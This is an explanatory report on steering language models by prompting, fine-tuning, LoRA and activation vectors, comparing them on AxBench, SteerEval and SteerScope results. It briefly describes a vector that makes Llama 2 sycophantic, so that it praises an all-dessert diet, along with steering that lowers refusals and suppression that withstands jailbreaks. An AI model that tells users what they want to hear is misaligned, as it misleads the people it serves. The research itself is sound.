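# Combining prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering to adjust language models

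## What are the ways to change how a language model behaves?

A large language model is a neural network that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A separate procedure picks one piece, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Companies train such a model on a large collection of text and then adjust it so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests or keeps to a house style. Steering means any deliberate, targeted change to a model's behaviour. A user can steer a model with a written instruction. Someone with access to the model can also retrain it, alter the numbers it computes as it runs, or change how the next piece of text is picked. Researchers have mostly studied these methods separately, though people often use several together.

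### Inside the model

Before a model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A separate step, called decoding, uses the model's probabilities to choose each new token. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the two simplest decoding rules, which are to always take the most probable token or to draw one at random according to the probabilities.

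A language model computes its output using two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are learned during training and stay the same whatever the user types. A large model has billions of them. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text, so they change with each new text.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that stacks dozens of layers. The usual picture of how the layers communicate comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model first looks up a starting list of numbers for each token. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that the list after layer $l$ is

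$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l).$$

The attention part of the layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the rest works on each token separately. The running total is called the residual stream. It is a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The model turns the stream's final value into probabilities for the next token.

Elhage and colleagues did their detailed analysis on toy models with at most two layers, but the additive structure is part of the design, so it holds for models of any size. Anything added to the stream, whether by a layer or by someone outside the model, therefore stays there unless a later layer removes it. A change at one token can affect only that token and later ones, because information flows only forward through the text.

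### Four places to intervene

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), an IBM Research paper that accompanies a software toolkit, sorts steering methods by the part of the model they act on. It calls each method, together with its settings, a control, and the place where the method acts a control surface. The unsteered model is written $p_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $x$ is the user's prompt. Controls at each surface change a different part of that expression.

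| Control surface | IBM's term | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | input control | $p_\theta(\sigma(x))$ | put a few solved examples before the question |
| Weights | structural control | $p_{\theta'}(x)$ | train the model further on sample answers |
| Activations | state control | $p_\theta^{h}(x)$ | add a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream |
| Output | output control | $d(p_\theta)(x)$ | search among continuations for one that a second model rates highly |

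Here $\sigma$ is any function that rewrites the prompt, and $\theta'$ is a new set of weights. The $h$ stands for hooks, small pieces of code that change activations at a chosen point before the computation continues. The $d$ is a change to decoding, such as forbidding certain tokens or reordering candidates, that leaves the model's own computation unchanged.

The four ways to change a model's behavior differ in whether they last and what access they require. According to IBM's toolkit documentation, *Steering Controls*, only changes to the weights persist in the saved model. Changes to the prompt, activations or output end when the operator removes the control. Changing a prompt requires no access to the model's internals. Changing the weights requires access to them and usually a training setup, changing activations requires access to the hidden states, and controlling the output requires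 at least the token probabilities. Someone who rents a model through a company's web interface can therefore always prompt it but can rarely steer its activations.

Some methods can be classified in more than one way. A soft prompt is a short run of trained vectors placed in front of the user's text, and IBM lists it as an example of structural control. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, train something very similar but treat it as control at the input. Researchers also use the word "steering" differently. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, reserve it for changes to activations, while Miehling and colleagues apply it to all four surfaces. Ostermann and colleagues compare text generation to a ball rolling over a landscape. Further training reshapes the land, a prompt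 moves the starting point, and a change to the activations deflects the ball as it rolls.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and LoRA

Prompts in research comparisons are written more carefully than what most users type. For *AxBench*, a benchmark that many later papers use, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had a second language model write a prompt for each target concept, then put that prompt before the actual request. For baseball, such a prompt might tell the model to work baseball into every response. Prompting requires no training, and anyone can reword a prompt. But the prompt takes up part of the text the model can take in at once, and its effect can't be increased by a set amount, such as a third. Radevski and colleagues also call prompting brittle, since two prompts with the same meaning can produce different behaviour.

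Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights. In its supervised form the developer collects requests $x$ with model answers $y$ and adjusts the weights, here $\Phi$, to make those answers more probable:

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The inner sum runs over the tokens of an answer, so training raises the probability of the sample answer's token at every position. In AxBench, the samples for each concept were 72 responses that mention it. Other forms of fine-tuning use a signal about which answers people prefer instead of sample answers.

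Full fine-tuning produces a complete new copy of the model for every task. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 175 billion weights and takes up 350 gigabytes, so a hundred adapted versions would fill 35 terabytes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, avoided this by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. Take one weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) replaces it with

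$$W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, the rank, is small. In GPT-3 a square matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers; with $r = 4$, the matrices $B$ and $A$ together hold 98,304. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so at first the addition does nothing, and then adjusts only $A$ and $B$. Hu and colleagues bet that the change a task requires is much simpler than the model itself, and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could be enough. The saved addition shrank to about 35 megabytes. An operator can fold it into $W$, which costs no extra time when the model runs, and later subtract it to get the original back.

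Unlike both kinds of training, a prompt leaves the weights unchanged and affects the model only while it is in the context. But chat models follow prompts as well as they do because their developers fine-tuned them to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen note that this can make prompting seem an unfair standard for judging other methods.

### Steering through activations

The idea of changing a network's output by changing its internal numbers is older than chatbots. Researchers on image generators had found directions that add a smile to a face, and in 2022 a group extracted "steering vectors" from a language model by running a separate optimisation for each sentence they wanted it to produce. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed that subtraction could produce such vectors without optimisation. They ran the model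 on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, recorded the residual stream at one layer each time, and took the difference. They then multiplied this vector by a chosen strength and added it at the same layer while the model processed a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the model produced an insult without the vector and a declaration of love with it. With a vector for weddings, over 90% of completions from GPT-2-XL, a small model even in 2023, contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

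In a paper originally titled *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner and colleagues reported the best results yet on reducing toxic language, but they withdrew that claim in a later revision. On a standard set of toxic prompts, their method cut toxicity by 20%, while the best competing method cut it by 29%. Their lasting contribution was showing that such a crude operation works at all.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a programme with two parts, reading and control. Reading means finding where a model represents a concept such as honesty. Researchers show the model contrasting texts, record its activations and look for a direction that separates the two kinds of text. Control means using that direction to change the model's behaviour, for example by adding it to the activations or removing it from them. Zou and colleagues also changed the model's weights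 by training LoRA matrices, so that the model would produce the altered activations by itself.

Researchers have used these terms loosely ever since. Turner and colleagues used "activation engineering", which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats as a synonym for "representation engineering". *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, keeps Zou and colleagues' division of representation engineering into reading and control. This convention is more useful. Representation engineering covers both, and activation steering is the control part, which changes activations while the model runs.

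A vector from a single pair of words also captures irrelevant features of those words. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer letter for the target behaviour and the other with the letter for its opposite. They subtracted the second prompt's activations at the answer letter from the first's, averaged the differences and added the result at every token after the user's prompt. Asked about eating only dessert at every meal, Meta's Llama 2 called it a great idea when they added their vector for sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear) and advised against it when they subtracted the vector.

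The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so this is a case of a general recipe that Wu and colleagues call difference in means, or DiffMean. Two-number activations are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) on texts that show the behaviour and (1, 1) on texts that do not. The steering vector is

$$(3, 1) - (1, 1) = (2, 0).$$

The second number does not vary with the behaviour, so it cancels. Now the model is processing a new text and its activation is (1.5, 2). Steering at strength 0.5 gives

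$$(1.5, 2) + 0.5 \times (2, 0) = (2.5, 2),$$

and a strength of −0.5 gives (0.5, 2), a push away from the behaviour. In real models the same sum runs over thousands of numbers. Wu and colleagues first rescale the vector to length 1, which here makes it (1, 0), and the same push then takes a strength of 1. Strengths from different papers are for this reason not comparable unless the vectors have the same length.

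### Scoring the result

Stronger steering can increase the target behaviour but make the response worse. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers reduced the quality of the text, and in AxBench, responses strayed further from the user's request as the steering strength increased. A fair score should therefore penalise a response that shows the target behaviour, such as mentioning baseball, but doesn't answer the request.

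Most of the comparisons in this field use the AxBench score or a close relative. A language model acting as judge rates each response 0, 1 or 2 on the target behaviour ($c$), on relevance to the request ($i$) and on fluency ($f$), and the score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 have a harmonic mean of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, a little below the ordinary average of 1.67. The difference matters most when any rating is 0, because the whole score is then 0. For example, a response with perfect baseball content and perfect English scores 0 if it has no relation to the question.

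With three possible ratings, a response can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Published figures are averages over many responses, so an average below 1 means that some responses failed outright on at least one criterion. An average of 0.6 means that at least 40% did. The score is based only on the response being rated, so researchers run separate tests for side effects elsewhere, such as a loss of general knowledge.

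### Why use more than one control

Real requests usually contain more than one requirement. Miehling and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for an email of at least 500 words that includes two given keywords and uses no commas. A customer-service system may have to answer briefly, in a friendly tone and in the customer's language. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) starts from a similar case, which combines a fixed output language with a rule about behaviour. Fine-tuning a separate model for each combination soon becomes impractical. Radevski and colleagues point out that $N$ behaviours allow $2^N$ combinations, or 32,768 for the 15 behaviours in their experiments.

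Turner and colleagues also suspect that activation steering might combine abilities that no prompt can. For example, a model that has learned from eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may have the abilities it needs to write eloquent mathematics. Yet there may be no prompt that gets it to do so, because none of its training text was both eloquent and mathematical. Activating the two abilities directly might work, but their paper reports no experiment that tests this.

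Most deployed models already combine several methods. Developers fine-tune a model on sample answers, fine-tune it again on human preferences, and then add a prompt. Miehling and colleagues note that combining these steps makes it hard to tell which one produced a given output. Using two or more controls on one model, at once or in sequence, is called composition.

Combining controls is hard, even when each one works alone. Radevski and colleagues count a response as correct only if it meets all its requirements. If three controls each succeed 90% of the time, independently of one another, all three will succeed together about 73% of the time. Sometimes the requirements conflict, as when a response must be in German, which capitalises every noun, and also use English-style title case. Controls can also disturb each other inside the model, an effect called interference, so that adding one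 weakens another or produces something nobody asked for.

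## Which method works best on its own?

A well-written prompt is still generally the best method for producing a single behaviour. Several activation methods have outperformed prompting since 2025 on the score most researchers use. But in the broadest comparison so far, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found no activation method that expressed the target behaviour more strongly than a prompt without also doing more damage elsewhere. Fine-tuning has mostly ranked between prompts and simple steering vectors. These rankings depend a good deal on what kind of behaviour researchers tried to produce and which side effects they counted.

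### AxBench, January 2025

Wu and colleagues ran AxBench on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights (2B and 9B). They steered the models towards four sets of 500 concepts, each taken from the label of a feature in a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, nearly all of them zero on any given token. A feature's label describes the text on which it is active. The steered model had to work the concept into its answers to ordinary requests, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the answers. The scores below range from 0 to 2 and are averaged over both models.

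| Method | What it changes | AxBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | input | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | activations, by a trained low-rank edit | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B only) | weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | activations, by a trained vector | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | activations, by a difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | activations, by the feature's own direction | 0.165 |

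Prompting came first and fine-tuning second. Wu and colleagues group the second-place method, LoReFT, with fine-tuning, but it trains an edit to the activations, so it is also an activation control as this report uses the term. Surprisingly, adding a sparse autoencoder's own direction for a concept worked worse than any other method in the table, even though the concepts came from sparse autoencoders.

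DiffMean's low score was due more to its choice of vector than to the technique of adding vectors. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), Wu, Yu and colleagues trained a vector on pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept and one without. Their method, RePS, trains the vector so that adding it makes the model favour the answer with the concept, and removing its direction from the activations makes the model favour the ordinary answer. Heyman and Vandeputte's *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports scores for one of the 9B concept sets of 0.322 for DiffMean, 0.892 for the RePS vector and 1.075 for prompting. Both DiffMean and RePS add one direction at one layer while the model runs, so a better direction closed about three quarters of the gap between DiffMean and prompting. Across Gemma models from 2B to 27B, RePS narrowed the gap to prompting but did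 not close it.

### Broad behaviours and exact wording

AxBench does not show whether steering vectors are weak in general or only on concepts like these. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark for testing how control changes as the target gets more specific. It has 72 concepts in three domains (personality, sentiment and language features), and each domain has three levels of detail.

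In the sentiment domain, for example, enthusiasm has three levels of specificity. At the broad level, the model only has to sound highly enthusiastic, in any way. At the middle level, it has to use celebratory emphasis where it would otherwise give neutral praise. At the most specific level, its answer has to contain the word "hooray", which anyone can check by searching the text.

Xu and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer from 0 to 4 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the request and how fluent it was. The score is again the harmonic mean of the three ratings. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the three domains.

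| Method | Broad behaviour | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |

DiffMean matches prompting on broad behaviours but does no better than the unmodified model on exact wording. Prompting stays near 3.0 at every level. RePS declines less than DiffMean because its vector was trained on the task, but it still loses a third of its score. (The paper's text gives DiffMean 2.76 on broad behaviours and 0.07 on exact wording, but its detailed results average to the figures above.)

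Xu and colleagues found that at the most specific level, the concept rating often stayed low even when they made the vectors strong enough that the rest of the answer began to deteriorate. One likely reason is that a fixed vector pushes every token in the same way. This works for a tone that runs through a whole answer, but works poorly for a word that has to appear once in the right place.

For broad behaviours, steering with vectors sometimes produced the target more strongly than prompting did. On Gemma, DiffMean's concept rating for personality was 3.16, against 2.57 for the plain prompt. Its lead in the overall score was smaller, at 3.10 against 2.99, because its fluency and relevance were weaker. On the other two models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, RePS and the plain prompt were about level on broad behaviours, but adding three examples to the prompt put prompting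 clearly ahead.

This helps to explain the AxBench results. Labels for autoencoder features are often narrow, and Wu and colleagues note that theirs lean towards individual tokens. A benchmark full of narrow targets will favour prompts. Narrow targets can't be the whole explanation, since the RePS vector scored 0.892 on the same concepts on which DiffMean did poorly. A direct test would sort AxBench's concepts by level and compare the scores within each level.

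### Activation methods that pass prompting on AxBench

The method in *Steer Like the LLM*, prompt steering replacement (PSR), has the highest AxBench scores of the activation methods compared here. It learns to imitate the changes that a prompt makes to the activations, with a strength that varies from token to token. A-PSR, the version that acts at every layer, scored 0.871 on the 2B model, compared with 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on the 9B model, compared with 1.075. The gains came from stronger expression of the concept, but relevance dropped noticeably on the 2B model.

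The same paper reports two further tests, whose results follow the same division that SteerEval found. For broad character traits (evil, sycophantic and prone to making things up), Heyman and Vandeputte set the steering strength so that the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text, then compared how strongly each showed the trait. A-PSR scored higher on all three models, by about one point out of 100 on the two Llama models and by 12 on Qwen. For formatting instructions, prompting beat A-PSR on three of four models, including Gemma 2 9B, where it scored 86% to A-PSR's 72%. Some of those instructions include a detail such as the number of sections, and a single trained direction per type of instruction cannot represent the number. Without these instructions, A-PSR beat prompting on three of the four models.

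Other researchers have trained a single network for all concepts, which avoids fitting a new vector for each one. HyperSteer, from 2025, takes a description of the concept and produces a steering vector. It scored 1.091 on the 9B set. *DIAL* (2026) describes a small add-on that uses the instruction to recompute its edit at every token. It scored 1.059, compared with 1.049 for prompting in the same run. On 100 concepts that neither DIAL nor its competitors had trained on, prompting scored higher, at 1.060 to DIAL's 1.036. DIAL also did much worse than prompting on instructions that a program can check, such as answering in JSON. Without a prompt, it satisfied at most 54% of those requests on Gemma 2 9B, while prompting satisfied 73%.

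By late 2026, the best activation methods and prompting scored within a few hundredths of each other on AxBench's concepts for the 9B model. But the AxBench score doesn't measure whether a method makes the model worse in other ways, such as by causing arithmetic errors or refusals of harmless questions.

### SteerScope, October 2026

SteerScope, the test suite that Yang and colleagues built, counts such losses. They ran 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B with 500 concepts. Nineteen of the methods change activations. The other four are two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Of the 15 metrics, one measures how strongly the answer expresses the concept, on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects:

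- relevance and fluency of the answer
- general knowledge, language understanding, easy mathematics and the ability to follow checkable instructions
- truthfulness and two forms of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

The remaining three metrics cover transfer to other languages and dependence on training data.

To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues take the loss on each metric relative to the unsteered model, divide it by the width of that metric's scale, and average:

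$$\text{side effect} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{\text{unsteered}_j-\text{steered}_j}{\text{range}_j}.$$

For metrics where lower is better, such as bias, the subtraction is reversed. A combined side effect of 0.10 means that the eleven abilities fell by an average of a tenth of their scales.

Most activation methods have an adjustable strength, so Yang and colleagues ran them at up to 14 settings and plotted concept expression against side effects as a curve for each method. A prompt is a single point on the same chart. No activation method on either model exceeded the prompt's concept expression without also having a larger combined side effect. At the strength that gave its best overall score, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Side effects generally grew with strength. Methods that compute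 a direction without training it, such as DiffMean, had larger side effects relative to their gains in concept expression than trained methods did.

No activation method beat the prompt on both measures at once. This doesn't make prompting the best choice for everyone, because A-PSR changed the model's behavior more than the prompt did, and some users may accept its worse result on the other measure.

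The next table comes from SteerScope's language test, which used 50 concepts and 20 requests per concept. Figures in every column but the last are changes from the unsteered model, in points on the 0–2 scale. The last column is the average overall gain in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish divided by the overall gain in English.

| Model | Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Overall gain | Share kept in other languages |
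|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 2B | LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 2B | SFT (13 concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 2B | A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 2B | DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 9B | Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| 9B | LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
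| 9B | SFT (15 concepts) | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 9B | A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| 9B | DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.88 |

The overall gain uses AxBench's formula. By that measure, A-PSR beats prompting on both models, as Heyman and Vandeputte reported. But on the 9B model, prompting barely reduced relevance, while A-PSR reduced it five times as much. LoRA performed almost as well as prompting on the 2B model and much worse on the 9B.

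Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the prompts used in these rows, one for each concept. Yang and colleagues also tried a fixed sentence that orders the model to include the concept even if the answer stops making sense. On the 9B model, this raised concept expression by 1.45, slightly more than A-PSR did, but lowered relevance by 0.51. Rewording a prompt can evidently trade relevance for concept expression much as changing the steering strength does, but in jumps whose size can't be known beforehand.

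#### Other languages

Outside English, the methods usually still conveyed the concept, but they did more damage to the responses. DiffMean on the 2B model had a concept gain of 0.31 both in English and on average across the other four languages. However, its relevance loss rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and its fluency loss from 0.26 to 0.58, which cut its overall gain by more than half. Of the 13 methods with a large enough English gain on that model for a meaningful comparison, 11 lost more relevance outside English. Prompting kept nearly all of its gain on both models, as did A-PSR on the 9B model.

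#### Training data

Each method normally learned from 144 labelled answers per concept, half with the concept and half without. Yang and colleagues reduced this to 72, 36, 12 and 6. DiffMean and HyperSteer kept a relatively large share of their full effect with a few examples, while A-PSR, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more.

However, a large share can still amount to a small gain. In a companion test with 24 examples per concept, the overall gains on the 9B model were 1.06 for prompting, 0.91 for A-PSR, 0.32 for SFT, 0.21 for DiffMean and 0.09 for LoRA. On the 2B model, DiffMean's gain was only 0.03. A-PSR no longer led prompting on either model. Results also varied with which 24 examples the researchers drew. On the 2B model, the typical spread was 0.12 for A-PSR and 0.16 for SFT. Prompting had no spread because it needs only a description of the concept.

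### The case for activation steering that remains

The best argument for choosing another method over prompting is adjustable strength. A person who prompts for a short answer and gets one too short can only reword the request and try again. *DIAL* reports that asking the model in the prompt to follow an instruction at a stated level, from 0 (ignore it) to 2 (follow it strongly), did not give fine control. As DIAL's own setting increased from 0.5 to 2, the concept rating rose smoothly from 0.20 to 1.42.

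DIAL's developers trained it to work at different strengths. They blended the model's predictions with and without the instruction in many proportions, and taught the add-on to reproduce each blend. An ordinary steering vector isn't trained this way, and its strength is a rougher control. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how rough, using the averaged-difference vectors of Panickssery and colleagues on four models of 7 to 8 billion weights and seven behaviours. For each model, behaviour and direction of push, Raj looked for the most effective strength that lowered scores on three ability benchmarks by no more than a set amount, then tested that strength on new questions.

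With a limit of one percentage point, the best permitted strength was zero in 32 of 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 passed the check. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 passed. Raising the limit to five points added little. Some of the failures under the one-point limit may reflect small samples and a cautious statistical test more than real damage.

Passing the check did not protect other abilities. At the three-point settings, accuracy on school mathematics problems, which were not among the three benchmarks, fell by 10 points on average, although most of the individual drops were too uncertain to confirm. Multiple-choice results also carried over unevenly to free writing. Sycophancy changed as intended, with ratings of 1.35, 2.29 and 2.77 out of 4 for a negative push, no push and a positive push. A negative push reduced refusal, but a positive push did not increase it. Hallucination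 rose slightly with a push in either direction. Raj did not test prompts, so these results show the limits of the vectors but not how they compare with prompting.

Activation steering can also express a concept more strongly than a carefully written prompt. In SteerScope's language test, A-PSR's concept gain was about a third higher than the generated prompt's on both models. Someone who needs the concept in nearly every answer and can accept some drift from the question may prefer A-PSR. Its advantage over prompting is firmer on the 2B model, where the blunt fixed-sentence prompt had a gain of only 0.77, than on the 9B model, where that prompt's gain was higher than A-PSR's.

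In both SteerEval and the character tests in *Steer Like the LLM*, activation methods could equal or beat a plain prompt for broad traits. Steering may also be harder for a user to undo. Wu, Yu and colleagues used RePS to keep a concept out of a model's answers, and this suppression withstood jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's instructions. The same jailbreaks often defeated a written instruction to avoid the concept.

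### How far the comparisons can be trusted

The models in these studies are small and old. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and the largest model, which Wu, Yu and colleagues steered, has 27 billion weights. Size matters for the ranking. In *Steer Like the LLM*, prompting's AxBench score rose from 0.731 on the 2B concept set to 1.075 on the 9B set, while LoRA's fell from 0.641 to 0.602. A-PSR's score also rose, and two sizes from one family are weak evidence that prompting's lead would keep growing in today's largest models.

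Language models did most of the judging. The evidence that GPT-4o-mini can judge answers comes from AxBench, where five people each rated 30 answers. Yang and colleagues report that the judge's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.58, about the same as the human ratings correlated with each other (0.57). Both figures show only moderate agreement. Averaging over hundreds of concepts reduces random error but does not remove any consistent bias in the judge. A difference like 1.120 against 1.075 is therefore too small to rank two methods by itself, though the large gaps, such as DiffMean's, are large enough to trust.

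This comparison gives all eleven side effects equal weight, but some developers, such as one building a mathematics tutor, would weight them differently. Yang and colleagues tested whether the result depends on the weights by drawing a million random sets of them. When every set was equally likely, the prompt remained unbeaten on both counts in more than 99.8% of draws on each model. When the draws put nearly all the weight on a few metrics, the figure was 89% on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B. The main result therefore holds under most weightings, but a user who cares about one or two side effects could still find an activation method that does better than the prompt on those.

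Training SFT for every concept would have taken too many resources, so Yang and colleagues ran it on 20 concepts. The language test could use only 13 of these on one model and 15 on the other, so SFT's rank relative to LoRA is uncertain. They also applied all single-layer methods at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model but only 48% through the 9B. Raj found that the best layer was between 35% and 52% of the way through the Llama and Mistral models and between 63% and 70% in Qwen. DiffMean may have done badly on the 2B model partly because layer 20 comes so late in it.

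AxBench and SteerScope also use an odd task, in which the model has to bring up a concept that the request doesn't need. The instructions for writing the prompts require including it even when it seems out of context. Developers more often want a tone, format or rule that suits the request, and SteerEval's broad targets are closer to that. On those targets, DiffMean scored somewhat above the plain prompt for personality and language features on all three models, and below it for sentiment.

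## Do prompting, steering and fine-tuning do the same thing inside the model?

Their effects overlap a good deal but are not the same. A prompt, a steering vector and a small fine-tune can all push a model's activations in a similar direction, and for a broad behaviour the model's answers may look much alike. The main difference is that a fixed steering vector adds the same numbers to the activations at every token, while a prompt or a change to the weights shifts them by different amounts at different tokens, depending on the text.

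If two of these methods make the same change inside the model, they are substitutes, and combining them is much like increasing the strength of one. Two methods that make different changes may each supply something the other lacks.

### One formula for weights and vectors

Much of a transformer's computation happens in linear layers. A linear layer takes a list of numbers $h$, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a fixed list $b$, the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write fine-tuning and activation steering as changes to this one step:

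$$h' = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2\,\Delta b).$$

Here $h'$ is the layer's output, $\Delta W$ and $\Delta b$ are the changes, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their strengths. Subtracting the original output leaves what the control adds to the activation:

$$\Delta h = m_1\,\Delta W\,h + m_2\,\Delta b.$$

A steering vector $v$ changes only the bias ($\Delta W = 0$ and $\Delta b = v$), so the output is the original $Wh + b$ plus the scaled vector $m_2 v$. LoRA changes only the weight matrix, with $\Delta W = BA$. Ordinary fine-tuning can change both.

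The weight term contains $h$ and the bias term does not, so LoRA's push varies from token to token. In the smallest possible LoRA, which has rank one, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row, so $BAh$ is the column $B$ multiplied by one number, $Ah$. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, a 2026 paper about the design behind many image generators, describes a rank-one LoRA as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. Suppose $B$ is (2, 0) and $A$ is (0, 1). On an activation of (1.5, 2), $Ah$ is 2 and the push is (4, 0). On (1.5, 0), $Ah$ is 0 and there is no push. A steering vector of (2, 0) at strength 1 would add (2, 0) in both cases.

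The formula shows where each method acts, but training could still put very different numbers into $\Delta W$ and $\Delta b$. The formula also leaves out prompts, which change neither $W$ nor $b$. Experiments are needed to determine whether the methods behave alike.

### What happens as the strength grows

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on two quantities. For each request they took a pair of answers that differ in the target concept, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. Call the model's probabilities for the two answers $P_+$ and $P_-$. The preference log-odds measure how far the model leans towards the concept:

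$$\log\frac{P_+}{P_-}.$$

The utility log-odds measure how likely the model is to give a sensible answer of either kind:

$$\log\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}.$$

Suppose the two probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01 before steering, and 0.018 and 0.002 afterwards. (Real answers are far less probable than this.) Preference rises from log 3 to log 9, or from 1.1 to 2.2. Utility falls from −3.2 to −3.9 because the pair's combined probability has halved. The favourable review is now less likely in absolute terms, but more likely relative to the alternative.

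Utility in this sense is a narrow measure because a good review that is worded differently scores lower. Separating the two quantities also requires assuming that the model's tendency towards a concept is independent of its ability to answer the request.

The experiments used Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, with ten AxBench concepts and questions about psychopathy and power-seeking. Xu and colleagues trained steering vectors, LoRA additions and changes to one weight matrix, then varied the strength of each. The preference and utility curves had much the same shape for all three methods. Preference rose in a nearly straight line at low strengths, then the curve bent and flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength, fell as the strength grew in either direction, and eventually levelled off.

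Their explanation is geometric. They assume that ordinary text produces activations on or near a thin surface within the space of all possible activations, which they call a manifold. They also assume that the later layers work less reliably as activations move away from it. A factor $D(m)$ between 0 and 1 stands for this reliability at strength $m$, and the two curves become

$$\text{preference} = (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + c, \qquad \text{utility} = \beta' D(m) + c'.$$

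The number $\alpha$ is large when the push lines up with the concept's direction. At low strength, $D$ barely changes, so preference rises linearly. At high strength, the fall in $D$ cancels the gain. Utility has no $\alpha m$ term because of a further assumption that pushing towards a concept does not directly move the model towards or away from good answers.

These formulas fit the measured curves with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that a formula accounts for) above 0.95 in most cases. However, the preference formula has up to nine adjustable numbers, so it could fit many smooth curves. The results therefore support the shared shape well on these two models, but the manifold is only a plausible explanation for it.

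Xu and colleagues used the analysis to design a training objective called SPLIT. It raises the probability of both answers in a pair, which protects utility, and adds a penalty when the gap between them is smaller than a set margin. The next table gives the overall AxBench score for each kind of change and each training objective. SFT means training only on sample answers. The scores cover only ten concepts, so they are not comparable with those for the 500-concept sets.

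| Model | What changes | SFT | RePS | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | one weight matrix | 1.45 | 1.64 | 1.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | LoRA | 1.52 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | steering vector | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | one weight matrix | 1.13 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | steering vector | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

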